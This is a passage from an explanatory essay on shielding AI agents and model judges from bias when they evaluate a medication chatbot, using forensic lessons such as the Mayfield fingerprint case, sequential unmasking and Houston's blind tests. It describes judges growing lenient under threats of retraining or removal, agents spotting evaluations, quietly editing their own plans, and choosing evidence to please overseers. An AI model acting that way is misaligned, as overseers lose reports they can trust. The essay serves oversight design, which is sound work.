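The judge that grades the agent's work may need the same protection. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,520 answers to test questions, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) rated each answer safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The neutral condition didn't mention consequences, while the other three each included a short warning that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

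The biggest change in the main results came from DeepSeek-R1 on 150 borderline answers from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe in the neutral condition, 30.8% after the notice about removal, and 23.3% after the notice about release, which is about 15 fewer answers than in the neutral condition.

A judge biased toward protecting the model should have been most lenient when the model faced removal, and one biased toward protecting the public should have been stricter before a release. The judges showed neither pattern. The notices also described the evaluation, for example as a safety audit or as part of a monitoring programme, while the neutral prompt included no such description. The judges may therefore have been reacting to the notices' serious tone rather than to the consequences they mentioned. To test this, the experiment needed another notice that sounded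 equally important but mentioned no consequences.

The overall pattern is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of unsafe ratings fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons, so they count no change as leniency. Their detailed tables show 46 falls, 10 ties and 16 rises. Falls still far outnumber rises, but the comparisons aren't independent, because all three notices share one neutral run. If a judge happened to be strict in that run, it would look lenient under all three notices.

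The falls are also concentrated in one set of questions. The judges became more lenient in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench, but in only 16 of 36 on the other set, WildGuard. The study reports average falls across both sets of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each judge and notice, but averaging the entries in its tables gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. Some of this leniency made the ratings more accurate. Qwen wrongly rated 10% of the clearly safe HarmBench answers unsafe in the neutral condition and 7.3% with any of the notices.

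DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers searched this text for keywords suggesting that the notices had affected it. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias. But a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. The search also may not have worked, because the keywords included "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which ought to turn up by accident in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

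The conclusion is still plausible, because people's explanations also often omit what influenced them. Thompson recalls an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of socks and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They denied that position mattered and cited the socks' quality.

The study is weak evidence for a large effect, and it doesn't cover the leading commercial models. But the remedy takes almost no effort. The judge in the medication example can do its job without being told about the Friday release or how a low grade would affect it. The case manager should also write the judge's brief, because the team leader's original request contains everything that was withheld from the agent.

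### How the expectation gets through anyway

Removing a fact from a question can leave traces of it. In the experiment on race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either one outright when it wrote its own blinded questions, but 18% to 33% of the questions still contained gendered pronouns, depending on the instruction. For Qwen, the figure was 65% to 78%. A program that searched only for words such as "woman" or "male" would have marked most of these questions as clean.

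The evidence itself can also reveal the context. Kunkler and Roy's examples include underwear from a sexual assault case, whose size can show that the victim was a child, and hate mail that an examiner has to check for fingerprints. They recommend hiding everything except the feature being examined. If an examiner only has to compare graffiti symbols in a photograph, someone can first crop out the suspect painting them.

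The medication team can crop too, by sending only the exchanges about doses and removing dates and version numbers from the text. But if the fix taught the chatbot to explain why it won't give a dose, an agent that reads a few dozen conversations may notice two styles of refusal and guess that the more careful one is newer. The team can't delete the explanations, because they are part of what the agent has to judge.

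An agent can also guess from the task itself what the team wants. A company that asks how often its chatbot gives unsafe doses presumably hopes the answer is "rarely". The wording can make this more obvious. "Confirm that the remaining failures are minor" contains a conclusion, and "Did the fix work?" reveals that there was a fix. If the team asks for a second look only at the conversations the agent marked as failures, it signals that it would like fewer failures. The team should instead send a random mixture of failures and passes to a fresh instance. More capable models will probably be better at guessing what the team wants, and they may also recognise that they are part of an evaluation.

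The team can test for leaks before it trusts the labels. It gives the stripped brief to another fresh instance and asks it to guess whether each conversation came from before or after the fix. With 200 conversations from each version, guessing at random would give about 200 correct answers out of 400, and rarely more than 220. If the instance gets 260 right, something in the text still reveals the version, and the instance's explanations may help the team find it. Asking separately what the team hopes to hear would test whether the wording of the brief reveals that.

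An agent may be able to guess the version without letting the guess affect its labels, so a leak doesn't prove that the labels are biased. The team can test for bias by making counterfactual pairs from the clue. For instance, if the newer version always opens with the same greeting, a script can add that greeting to older conversations and remove it from newer ones. If the labels change with the greeting, the agent is judging the version as well as the dose.

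## Fixing the order: judge the evidence first, then see the rest

A team can't hide everything that might bias its agent. The pharmacist's model replies in the medication example are both useful and biasing, like a suspect's print. But a laboratory or team can decide when the examiner or agent sees such material, and can require a written judgment of the evidence first.

### Features that did not exist

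Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators after the Madrid train bombings of March 11, 2004. On March 19 the FBI identified it as Brandon Mayfield's, and agents soon began watching him around the clock. They arrested him on May 6. On May 19 the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and Mayfield went free the next day. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives this chronology and explains how three FBI examiners and a court-appointed examiner all wrongly matched the print to Mayfield.

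The misidentification was partly bad luck. As many as ten details in the print from the bag matched Mayfield's in position, direction and the number of ridges between them, which is extraordinarily rare for prints from different people. But the Inspector General also found circular reasoning. Where the print from the bag was murky, the examiners let details visible in Mayfield's print suggest what was there. Some of the features they used to identify Mayfield don't exist in Daoud's prints.

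A record from the database search helped to expose this. To run the search, the FBI had marked features on the print from the bag before it had a suspect. The investigators could compare those marks with the examiners' revised interpretation, made after they had seen Mayfield's print, and with the real features in Daoud's.

The watch list that Quigley-McBride and colleagues mention may have played no part in the original error, since the Inspector General concluded that the examiners knew nothing about Mayfield's religion or background when they first identified him. If so, a case manager couldn't have prevented the error by withholding the police file, because the misleading information was in the suspect's print.

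The FBI's written procedure was ACE-V, which already puts analysis before comparison. The Inspector General recommended that examiners write down the features they see in the print from the scene before they compare it with anyone's. Without that record, an examiner may later reinterpret the print without noticing.

### Sequential unmasking and its successors

Linear information flow is the rule that examiners reason from the evidence to the reference material, not the reverse. According to Dror, the FBI Laboratory emphasized this rule more partly because of the Mayfield findings.

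Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, worked out how to enforce the rule for DNA. A DNA profile lists the alleles, or genetic variants, that a person carries at certain places in the genome. In a mixture, the analyst has to decide which alleles could have come from the same person. A weak sample may also fail to show some of a contributor's alleles, which analysts call dropout. The procedure has five steps:

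1. The analyst lists the alleles in the evidence, estimates how many people contributed and judges how likely dropout is.
2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude someone as a contributor.
3. If the sample is expected to contain a particular person's DNA, such as the victim's in a sexual assault, the analyst sees that profile and updates the list.
4. The laboratory calculates what share of the population would fit as the remaining contributor.
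5. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles and checks them against the list.

Suppose a suspect carries an allele that is missing from the sample. An analyst who already knows this may decide that the allele dropped out, and so not exclude the suspect. Under the procedure, the analyst has to say whether dropout was likely before seeing any suspect's profile. The analyst also does the calculation before seeing the profiles, because it's only valid if nobody has adjusted the criteria to fit a particular person.

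Krane and colleagues argued that laboratories could adopt the procedure immediately. Laboratories already interpret evidence without a suspect when they search a DNA database for one.

In 2015 Dror, Thompson, Krane and four others extended the idea to other kinds of comparison as Linear Sequential Unmasking. Their version lets examiners change their first judgment within limits, because a second look at a smudged print sometimes reveals a real feature. Examiners also record how confident they are from the start, since changing a judgment about a feature they had called doubtful is easier to defend than changing one about a feature they had called certain.

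LSU-E, the 2021 expansion, uses its three ratings to set the order in which experts see information. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, give the example of a pathologist who examines the body before reading the medical history. They also recommend that experts note whether their provisional conclusion has changed after each new piece of evidence.

### Does the order reduce mistakes?

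When the DNA procedure appeared, the biologist Jeffrey Wells replied that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, and that if laboratories adopted the procedure, nobody would know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues answered that expectations affect human judgment in so many settings that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts are immune. They cited experiments from other forensic fields, but another correspondent, Brent Ostrum, checked them and found that several had tested only students. Another of the experiments, which tested 180 mental health experts, showed no significant bias.

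There is better evidence that order can change a judgment. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students estimated the chance of a military attack from a series of messages. Putting a confirming message from an expert first raised the estimates, and putting a disconfirming message from a friend first lowered them.

That doesn't settle which order is best, and experts disagree. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case. The file held a video of the police interview, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect. Applying LSU-E's criteria, Otgaar and colleagues would watch the video first, then read the transcript and finally the suspect's statement. Sixteen of the psychologists chose that order, but 19 put the transcript before the video. Some worried that the child's visible emotions would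 sway them, while others trusted the video because nobody had interpreted it. The survey recorded preferences, so it can't show whether either order leads to better conclusions.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested this order and found that it didn't help. They asked 308 people, most of whom had no experience of such work, to judge how likely a fictional rapist was to offend again. Participants filled in part of a standard scale based on age and criminal record, which, if scored correctly, showed a below-average risk. They then said whether their own assessment of the risk was higher, lower or the same. Two of the three groups also read details that play no part in the scale, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim.

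| When the group read the irrelevant details | Filled in the scale correctly | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 of 106 (81%) | 48% |
| After filling in the scale | 79 of 103 (77%) | 72% |
| Before filling in the scale | 67 of 99 (68%) | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Moving the irrelevant details after the scale made almost no difference to the final assessment. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the order had no effect as if it reduced the bias. That figure fell to 2.75 when the researchers excluded people who had filled in the scale incorrectly, so a small benefit remains possible.

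The middle column is more encouraging. Neither of the first two groups had read the irrelevant details when they filled in the scale. Together, 79% of them got it right, compared with 68% of those who had read everything. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 30 experiments, and the extra reading may have distracted people rather than biased them. Still, the order may have protected the first judgment but not the last, which people made with the irrelevant details fresh in their minds.

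Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant details, not show them later. They also pointed out that the researchers had told participants the correct score, which nobody tells a real expert. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on what to leave out, so irrelevant details will often reach them anyway. They agree that studies should now test experts and cover the whole procedure instead of one part of it.

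According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025), the questioned-documents section of Costa Rica's forensic service ran a pilot with training, linear sequential unmasking and blind proficiency tests, and the service regards the pilot as a foundation for wider use. The department gives no error rates. Because the section used all three measures, even a clear improvement wouldn't show how much linear sequential unmasking had contributed.

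The evidence therefore supports fixing the order mainly as a way to get a first judgment that later information hasn't influenced. It doesn't yet show that fixing the order makes the final conclusion correct more often.

### The order of work for the agent and the judge

A team can enforce the order more strictly on a model than a laboratory can on a person, because a model can't look ahead at a file it hasn't received. For each of the 400 conversations, the team could proceed like this:

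1. A fresh session receives the policy and one conversation. The agent records its label, the passage that decided it and how confident it is.
2. A script stores this record where the agent can't edit it.
3. The agent receives the pharmacist's reply to the same question. It may change the label, but only for a reason that refers to the policy.
4. The script stores the new label and the reason beside the first label.
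5. When all the sessions have finished, the script calculates the failure rates from both sets of labels.

Suppose the first labels give 40 failures (20%) among the 200 conversations from before the fix and 34 (17%) among the 200 from after it. After reading the pharmacist's replies, the agent changes nine passes to failures in the earlier half and three in the later half. The failure rates are now 24.5% and 18.5%, so the apparent benefit of the fix has doubled from 3 percentage points to 6.

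The agent didn't know which version of the chatbot had written each reply. But if the team trained the fix on replies by the same pharmacist, the new version will sound more like the reference material, and the agent may have marked the old version down for sounding different. The logged reasons can help settle this. If the agent keeps objecting that a reply doesn't mention kidney disease, which the policy doesn't require, the team should keep the first labels. With only the final labels, the team would have reported the 6 points and had no reason to doubt them.

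A model judge can follow the same order by labelling the conversation before it reads the agent's label and explanation. Otherwise the agent's argument may suggest a reading of an ambiguous reply that the judge wouldn't have reached alone, much as Mayfield's print influenced the examiners.

The evidence for this is indirect. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a correct reference answer helped judges on questions with a single right answer but not on news summaries. A judge's own answer could mislead it in the same way, and that answer may also be wrong. Answering first therefore seems better suited to assigning a label of "failure" or "pass" than to grading a whole report.

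### One conversation per session

Each session holds only one conversation because a model's earlier verdicts can affect its next one. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models judged 63 items in new sessions and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly divided.

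Temkit ran each combination ten times and took the most frequent answer as the model's usual verdict. The history changed that verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. The share was 29% for code but 6% for meals, perhaps because "ready for use" is a vaguer standard than "healthy". Some of the changes must be ordinary inconsistency, since the models' answers also varied between new sessions. No user had expressed an opinion, so this isn't sycophancy.

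Shifts were more than twice as large, relative to their spread, for the items the model had been most undecided about in new sessions. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty, so splitting the 400 conversations into batches of 20 wouldn't help much. Shuffling them wouldn't be enough either, because an evenly divided history also affected the verdicts. Temkit recommends starting a new session for every item.

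For the medication team, using a new session for each conversation also closes one of the leaks, because an agent that sees only one conversation can't compare two styles of refusal and work out which version is newer. But the team has to send the policy 400 times, and the agent can't remember how it treated the last hedged answer. The team therefore has to make clear in the policy whether a hedged answer is a failure, or the agent will judge hedged answers differently in different sessions.

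### Committing to a plan before the results

An agent that analyses data should also settle its method before it sees its own results. The agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues diverged as they used early results to choose their next analyses. A written plan that fixes the method and defines success can prevent some of this. The medication team might decide in advance that hedged answers count as failures, that the first labels are the official ones, and that the fix has worked only if the failure rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. A script or another person should apply the rule, because in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues it gave little protection when the same agent wrote and applied it.

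Scientists often preregister such a plan, meaning they register it publicly before they collect data. This works less well when a language model produces the data, because researchers can try prompts on the model for weeks, keep the one that gives the result they want, and only then register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers would develop the method on current models and register it, along with rules for which future models qualify. They would then run the analysis on the first qualifying model released.

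They tested this on 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, models looked for AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which should have contained none. In the second, models read 100 pairs of daily food logs and said which day had fewer calories. The later day should have had fewer about half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if its result was at least 3 percentage points above the true figure.

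Hacks that succeeded on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food logs. In the experiment that Thomas and colleagues preregistered themselves, six of seven failed on the new model.

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often a combination succeeds anyway. In the full food-log results, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and method crossed the threshold. A method that had just succeeded on one model succeeded on the next model 27% of the time, so a dishonest researcher gained almost nothing by picking a successful one. For the reviews, the corresponding rates were 12% and 26%, so part of the advantage carried over. The food-log threshold was also low. A model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about three times in ten, so some of the hacks were probably luck.

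Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the delay would hide real effects. They found that the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days, which is too long for a team that hopes to release within a week. Such a team could instead finalize its prompt using old conversations, then run it once on conversations nobody has used before.

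Waiting for a new model protects against a method that exploits one model's quirks, but not against a bias that models share. If the next model also leans toward the result its overseer hopes for, a preregistered request that mentions the team's hopes will still produce a biased count.

### Reading the work before the model's verdict

Order also matters when people review a model's work, because seeing a label or score first leads them to expect a particular answer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a criminal and three candidates that software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly gave each candidate a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84.

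Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the criminal on a scale from 1 to 7. The candidate with the highest score got an average rating of 4.21, and the other two got 3.58 and 3.20. But the scores didn't affect whom participants accused. Of the 110 who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

In a second task, the candidates came with random biographical details instead of scores. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, about twice the share for either of the others. The tasks also used different faces, so the experiment can't show that a story biases people more than a number does. Most participants did badly on an attention check, which may have weakened both effects.

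Stewart and Kukucka also describe an earlier experiment with fingerprint examiners, whose work is closer to that of a professional reviewer. Researchers shuffled the candidate prints from a database search, so a print's position on the list had no bearing on whether it matched. The examiners still spent longer on the print at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

One remedy they suggest is to hide the software's scores until the user has recorded a decision, then reveal them and log any change to that decision. They accept that this might not prevent bias, but it would show how much the scores had influenced the user.

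The equivalent rule for AI oversight is to inspect the work before reading the model's verdict on it. The team leader could label a random sample of 40 conversations before opening the agent's labels or the judge's grade. If the agent supplies a list of doubtful cases, a script should shuffle it and remove the confidence scores. A colleague with no stake in the release would be a better choice to label the sample, because the leader starts out hoping that the fix worked.

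### Wrong first answers and altered records

Recording a first judgment can also make it harder to reconsider. On April 13, 2004, the Spanish police reported that their comparison of Mayfield's print was negative. The FBI examiners declared themselves "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The Inspector General attributed the failure to reconsider mainly to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its examiners. By then the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, which probably contributed.

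Psychologists call this pull toward a first answer anchoring. In a study that Otgaar and colleagues cite, students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and tended to stick with it in their final verdict. A model judge that first writes a wrong label may likewise reject the agent's correct label because the two differ. The team can reduce this risk by having one session write the judge's label and a second session compare it with the agent's, with the source of each label hidden.

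The team should also test how freely to let the agent revise its labels. It could have the agent label 50 conversations on which several pharmacists agree, then show it the reference replies and let it revise its labels. Revision is worth allowing if the agent corrects, say, eight wrong labels and makes two right ones wrong, but the first labels should stand if those numbers are reversed.

A commitment can also change without anyone noticing. An agent that can edit its own plan may add a convenient exclusion as a "clarification", or write the plan after seeing the result in a trial run. Storing a timestamped copy of the plan where the agent can't edit it prevents the unnoticed exclusion. If the team also logs when the agent first opened the data, a plan written after the trial run is easier to detect.

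A vague plan also lets researchers make choices after seeing which ones help, even if they never edit it. The template from Thomas and colleagues therefore requires them to define an invalid answer, say how often they will repeat a failed request, and state when they will abandon a model. A team could still register five precise, dated plans and report only the one that worked, so the final report should list them all.

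## Checking independently: blind verification and hidden test cases

A record of plans and first judgments makes a convenient change easier to notice, but it can't reveal an honest mistake. Crime laboratories try to catch mistakes by having a second examiner check the work, which is the V (verification) in ACE-V. But the second examiner can often see the first one's notes and conclusion, which makes the check much weaker.

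Suppose a verifier who doesn't know the first examiner's conclusion agrees with 95% of correct conclusions and 10% of wrong ones. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the conclusion is right by 9.5. A verifier who knows the conclusion and leans toward it might agree with 99% of correct conclusions and 80% of wrong ones. Agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, so it should barely raise a jury's confidence in the conclusion.

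The Oregon court that excluded a firearms verification on April 18, 2024 had a similar concern. In the passage Dror quotes, it found "reasons to question the value of the verifier's conclusion."

Experiments have had mixed results on how strongly a colleague's opinion influences examiners. Cooper and Meterko found four studies in which knowing an earlier conclusion caused bias, but a colleague's opinion didn't affect the bloodstain analysts in Thompson's project. A laboratory that shows the verifier the first result still can't tell whether any agreement was independent. In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know the first result, so it can't influence their conclusion.

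### Counting the same witness twice

Dror describes two ways people who should work independently come to share a bias. In a bias cascade, one piece of biasing information reaches several of them. For example, a crime scene investigator learns that the suspect has a criminal record and mentions it to the fingerprint examiner. In a bias snowball, each later examiner receives that information along with the conclusions other people reached under its influence.

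Suppose a witness's identification is four times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, and a DNA result is ten times as likely. If the two are independent and the odds of guilt start out even, the court should reach odds of 4 × 10, or 40 to 1. But if the DNA examiner knew about the identification and let it raise the reported strength of the DNA result from 10 to 40, the court would count the identification twice and reach odds of 4 × 40, or 160 to 1. The apparent chance that the suspect is innocent would fall from 1 in 41 to 1 in 161 without any new evidence.

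A fingerprint comparison worth 5 to 1 shows how a snowball differs from a cascade:

| What the examiners know | DNA result as reported | Fingerprint result as reported | Odds the court calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own evidence | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Both know about the witness (cascade) | 40 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 3,200 to 1 |
| The fingerprint examiner also knows the DNA result (snowball) | 40 to 1 | 800 to 1 | 128,000 to 1 |

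These figures are for the extreme case in which each examiner absorbs everything they hear. Dror says that snowballs occur frequently but doesn't measure how often they happen or how large they are.

The medication team could easily create a snowball effect. The agent reads in the request that the team expects success, so it labels borderline conversations leniently. The judge reads the same request and the agent's report, and grades the report favourably. The team leader then treats the report and the grade as two separate reasons to believe what the team already hoped.

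### Houston's blind checks

The crime laboratory in Houston, which already used case managers, began hiding the first examiner's results from some verifiers in 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that its firearms examiners completed 40 blind verifications by the end of 2018. In eight of them, the two examiners reached different conclusions and met to discuss their reasons. Each pair eventually agreed, so the laboratory never needed a third examiner.

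An initial disagreement rate of 20% suggests that the blind check revealed differences that an ordinary check might have hidden, although Hundl and colleagues don't give the rate for ordinary checks. They also don't say which examiner changed their mind or whether the final answers were correct. A discussion can end because one examiner has better evidence or is more senior, so the laboratory should keep both original conclusions.

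Two examiners can also agree on a wrong answer. To find such errors, Houston uses blind proficiency tests, which are cases with known answers mixed into ordinary work. Examiners know that the programme exists but not which cases are tests. A quality division separate from the testing sections prepares the evidence, invents the names and offences, and submits requests under the names of police officers who have agreed to this. By 2018 Houston aimed for tests to make up about 5% of each section's casework.

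Examiners in ordinary proficiency tests know they are being tested, which may make them look more accurate than they are. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories received both announced and disguised test samples. The laboratories missed more findings and reported more false ones on the disguised samples.

All 901 completed cases in Houston's headline figures were satisfactory. Of these, 861 were hidden tests, and examiners recognized 51 of them (about 6%) as tests. The other 40 were blind verifications, which examiners knew they were doing. The table's last column gives the highest error rate that would still have had at least a 5% chance of producing no errors.

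| Section | Hidden tests completed | Spotted | Error rate that zero errors can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 3% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 19% |

More than three quarters of the tests were in toxicology and seized drugs, where examiners rely heavily on instruments. The perfect record is therefore weak evidence about firearms comparison, where examiners have much more discretion. The standard for "satisfactory" was also lenient in some cases. If no fingerprints appeared on an object, the examiner passed by using the correct sequence of techniques.

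The hidden test cases did expose faults outside the examiners' own analysis. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and tested the drugs in a way that made that work impossible. The laboratory then added another check.

Examiners spotted tests through small details. The handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's, several blood kits had consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun. The laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card for each correct guess and charged a dollar for a wrong one. It then used the examiners' explanations to make later tests harder to spot, for example by having staff fill out forms with their nondominant hands.

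Supplies for toxicology cost about $28,900 in 2018, mostly for blood tubes with known alcohol levels. Supplies for the other sections cost about $1,100, while the announced tests the laboratory bought for those sections cost about $26,200. Staff time is the larger expense. Five people ran the programme alongside other duties, and Hundl and colleagues think a laboratory needs at least two full-time employees for it.

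### Judges that make the same mistakes

A team can easily hide the agent's labels from a second model, but hiding them doesn't remove the mistakes that models share because of similar training.

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and the team accepts the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

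If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority errs 2.8% of the time. If all three always err on the same cases, the majority errs 10% of the time, which is no better than using one judge.

Current models fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same questions. They then converted the average correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

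effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Five small open models, each used with two kinds of prompt, formed a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This figure measures the precision of the panel's average, not the accuracy of its majority verdict.

The leading models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 400 questions, they averaged 92% accuracy and their majority verdict was 93.3% accurate. The majority verdict of three independent judges with the same average would have been about 98% accurate. On 300 questions from a dataset about safety, the three models averaged 71% and their majority verdict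 only 68%.

Choosing leading models from different companies as judges did little to reduce shared errors. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was much lower, at 0.07. Hossain and colleagues say the mixed panel gave the best majority verdicts, but their detailed results support this only for the safety questions. On the other set of questions, three strong judges with similar errors did better than eleven judges of mixed quality.

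*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem with nine older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of these questions divided people too, so a few of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

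Given these results, the medication team should check how much agreement between models can be trusted. Suppose pharmacists label 100 conversations, and the agent and a second model each get ten wrong. If the errors were independent, the two models would share about one. If they share six, the correlation is about 0.56, and their agreement on a borderline conversation is weak evidence that they are right. If people review only the disagreements, they will never find the shared errors, so the team should also have them review a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

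### What judges do with other opinions

Shared training is a reason to use different models, but verdicts should still be hidden. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated how other opinions affect an answer from how they affect the judge who rates it. A model answered a question, read the views of six invented people, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six views and once after seeing them.

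On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the answers' measured support for a particular false claim rose from 14.2% to 32.6% when all six people endorsed the claim and fell to 9.0% when all six were right.

The views also changed the ratings of identical answers, but the direction varied by judge. One judge, a Mistral model, gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and a Qwen model showed almost no change on these questions. Averaging the six judges' ratings could therefore hide the effect.

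The people were invented and most of the judges were small models, so the size of the effect may differ for a leading model that reads a real colleague's report. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate the answer before seeing the discussion, then report whether the discussion changes the rating. They don't argue for hiding the discussion permanently, because it may contain useful information.

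### Evidence chosen to please

A human reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's verdict may still depend on the agent to choose the evidence. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the fix works. A randomly chosen conversation has a 95% chance of being safe if the fix works and an 80% chance if it doesn't. If ten randomly chosen conversations are all safe, the odds that the fix works are multiplied by (0.95/0.80)¹⁰, or about 5.6, and the leader's confidence rises to 85%. But an agent biased toward pleasing the leader could find ten safe conversations whether or not the fix works. Those ten conversations would be no evidence that it works, yet a leader who took them for a random sample would still become 85% confident.

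*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* makes the same point with a model of a user who reasons perfectly, and adds that such users get no closer to the truth on average.

In an experiment from the same work, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence, and received another sequence from a chatbot.

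| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instruction (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. More people in the random group than in the others dropped out before the final confidence rating, so the exact gap in confidence is uncertain. A number puzzle is also very different from a decision to release a medical chatbot. But the result supports the easy precaution of letting a script choose the conversations that the leader reads.

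### Repeating the analysis many times

Besides choosing conversations, an agent can try many analyses and report the one that best supports a conclusion. A reviewer who reads only the final report doesn't see the others, which is how 86% of the analyses by agents with opposing beliefs passed an AI review.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to measure what such a reviewer can't see. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how unusual the result would be if the researcher drew new data and there were no real effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how unusual the result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones,

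m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Suppose the medication agent reports that the fix cut the failure rate by 13 percentage points. The team collects 200 acceptable analyses that treat hedged answers, repeated questions and incomplete conversations differently. If only three of them show a fall of at least 13 points, m is 2 × 3/200, or 0.03. The agent's result is possible, but it is near the extreme of what acceptable analyses of the data produce.

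Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A model writes several researcher roles, some with opposing beliefs and one neutral.
2. Several agents in each role analyse the data and log every analysis they try.
3. Reviewing agents criticise the analyses, and the method discards any that still contain major errors after revision.
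4. The position of the reported result among the remaining analyses gives the m-value.

For the question about immigration and welfare, this left 4,392 of more than 6,000 analyses and cost about $100. The middle 95% of their results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Miao and colleagues then placed the human teams' published analyses in this distribution. If the teams' choices had been typical, about 5% of their analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' fell below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

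An m-value doesn't prove that a result is right or wrong. A correct result can have a low m-value, since the best analysis may be one that few people think of. A wrong result can have a high one, because the reference analyses come from models. If every agent treats hedged answers too leniently, a lenient report will look typical. When an OpenAI model replaced Claude, the human analyses ranked in nearly the same order. This shows that the method is stable, but it doesn't rule out bias, since models with shared biases would also agree.

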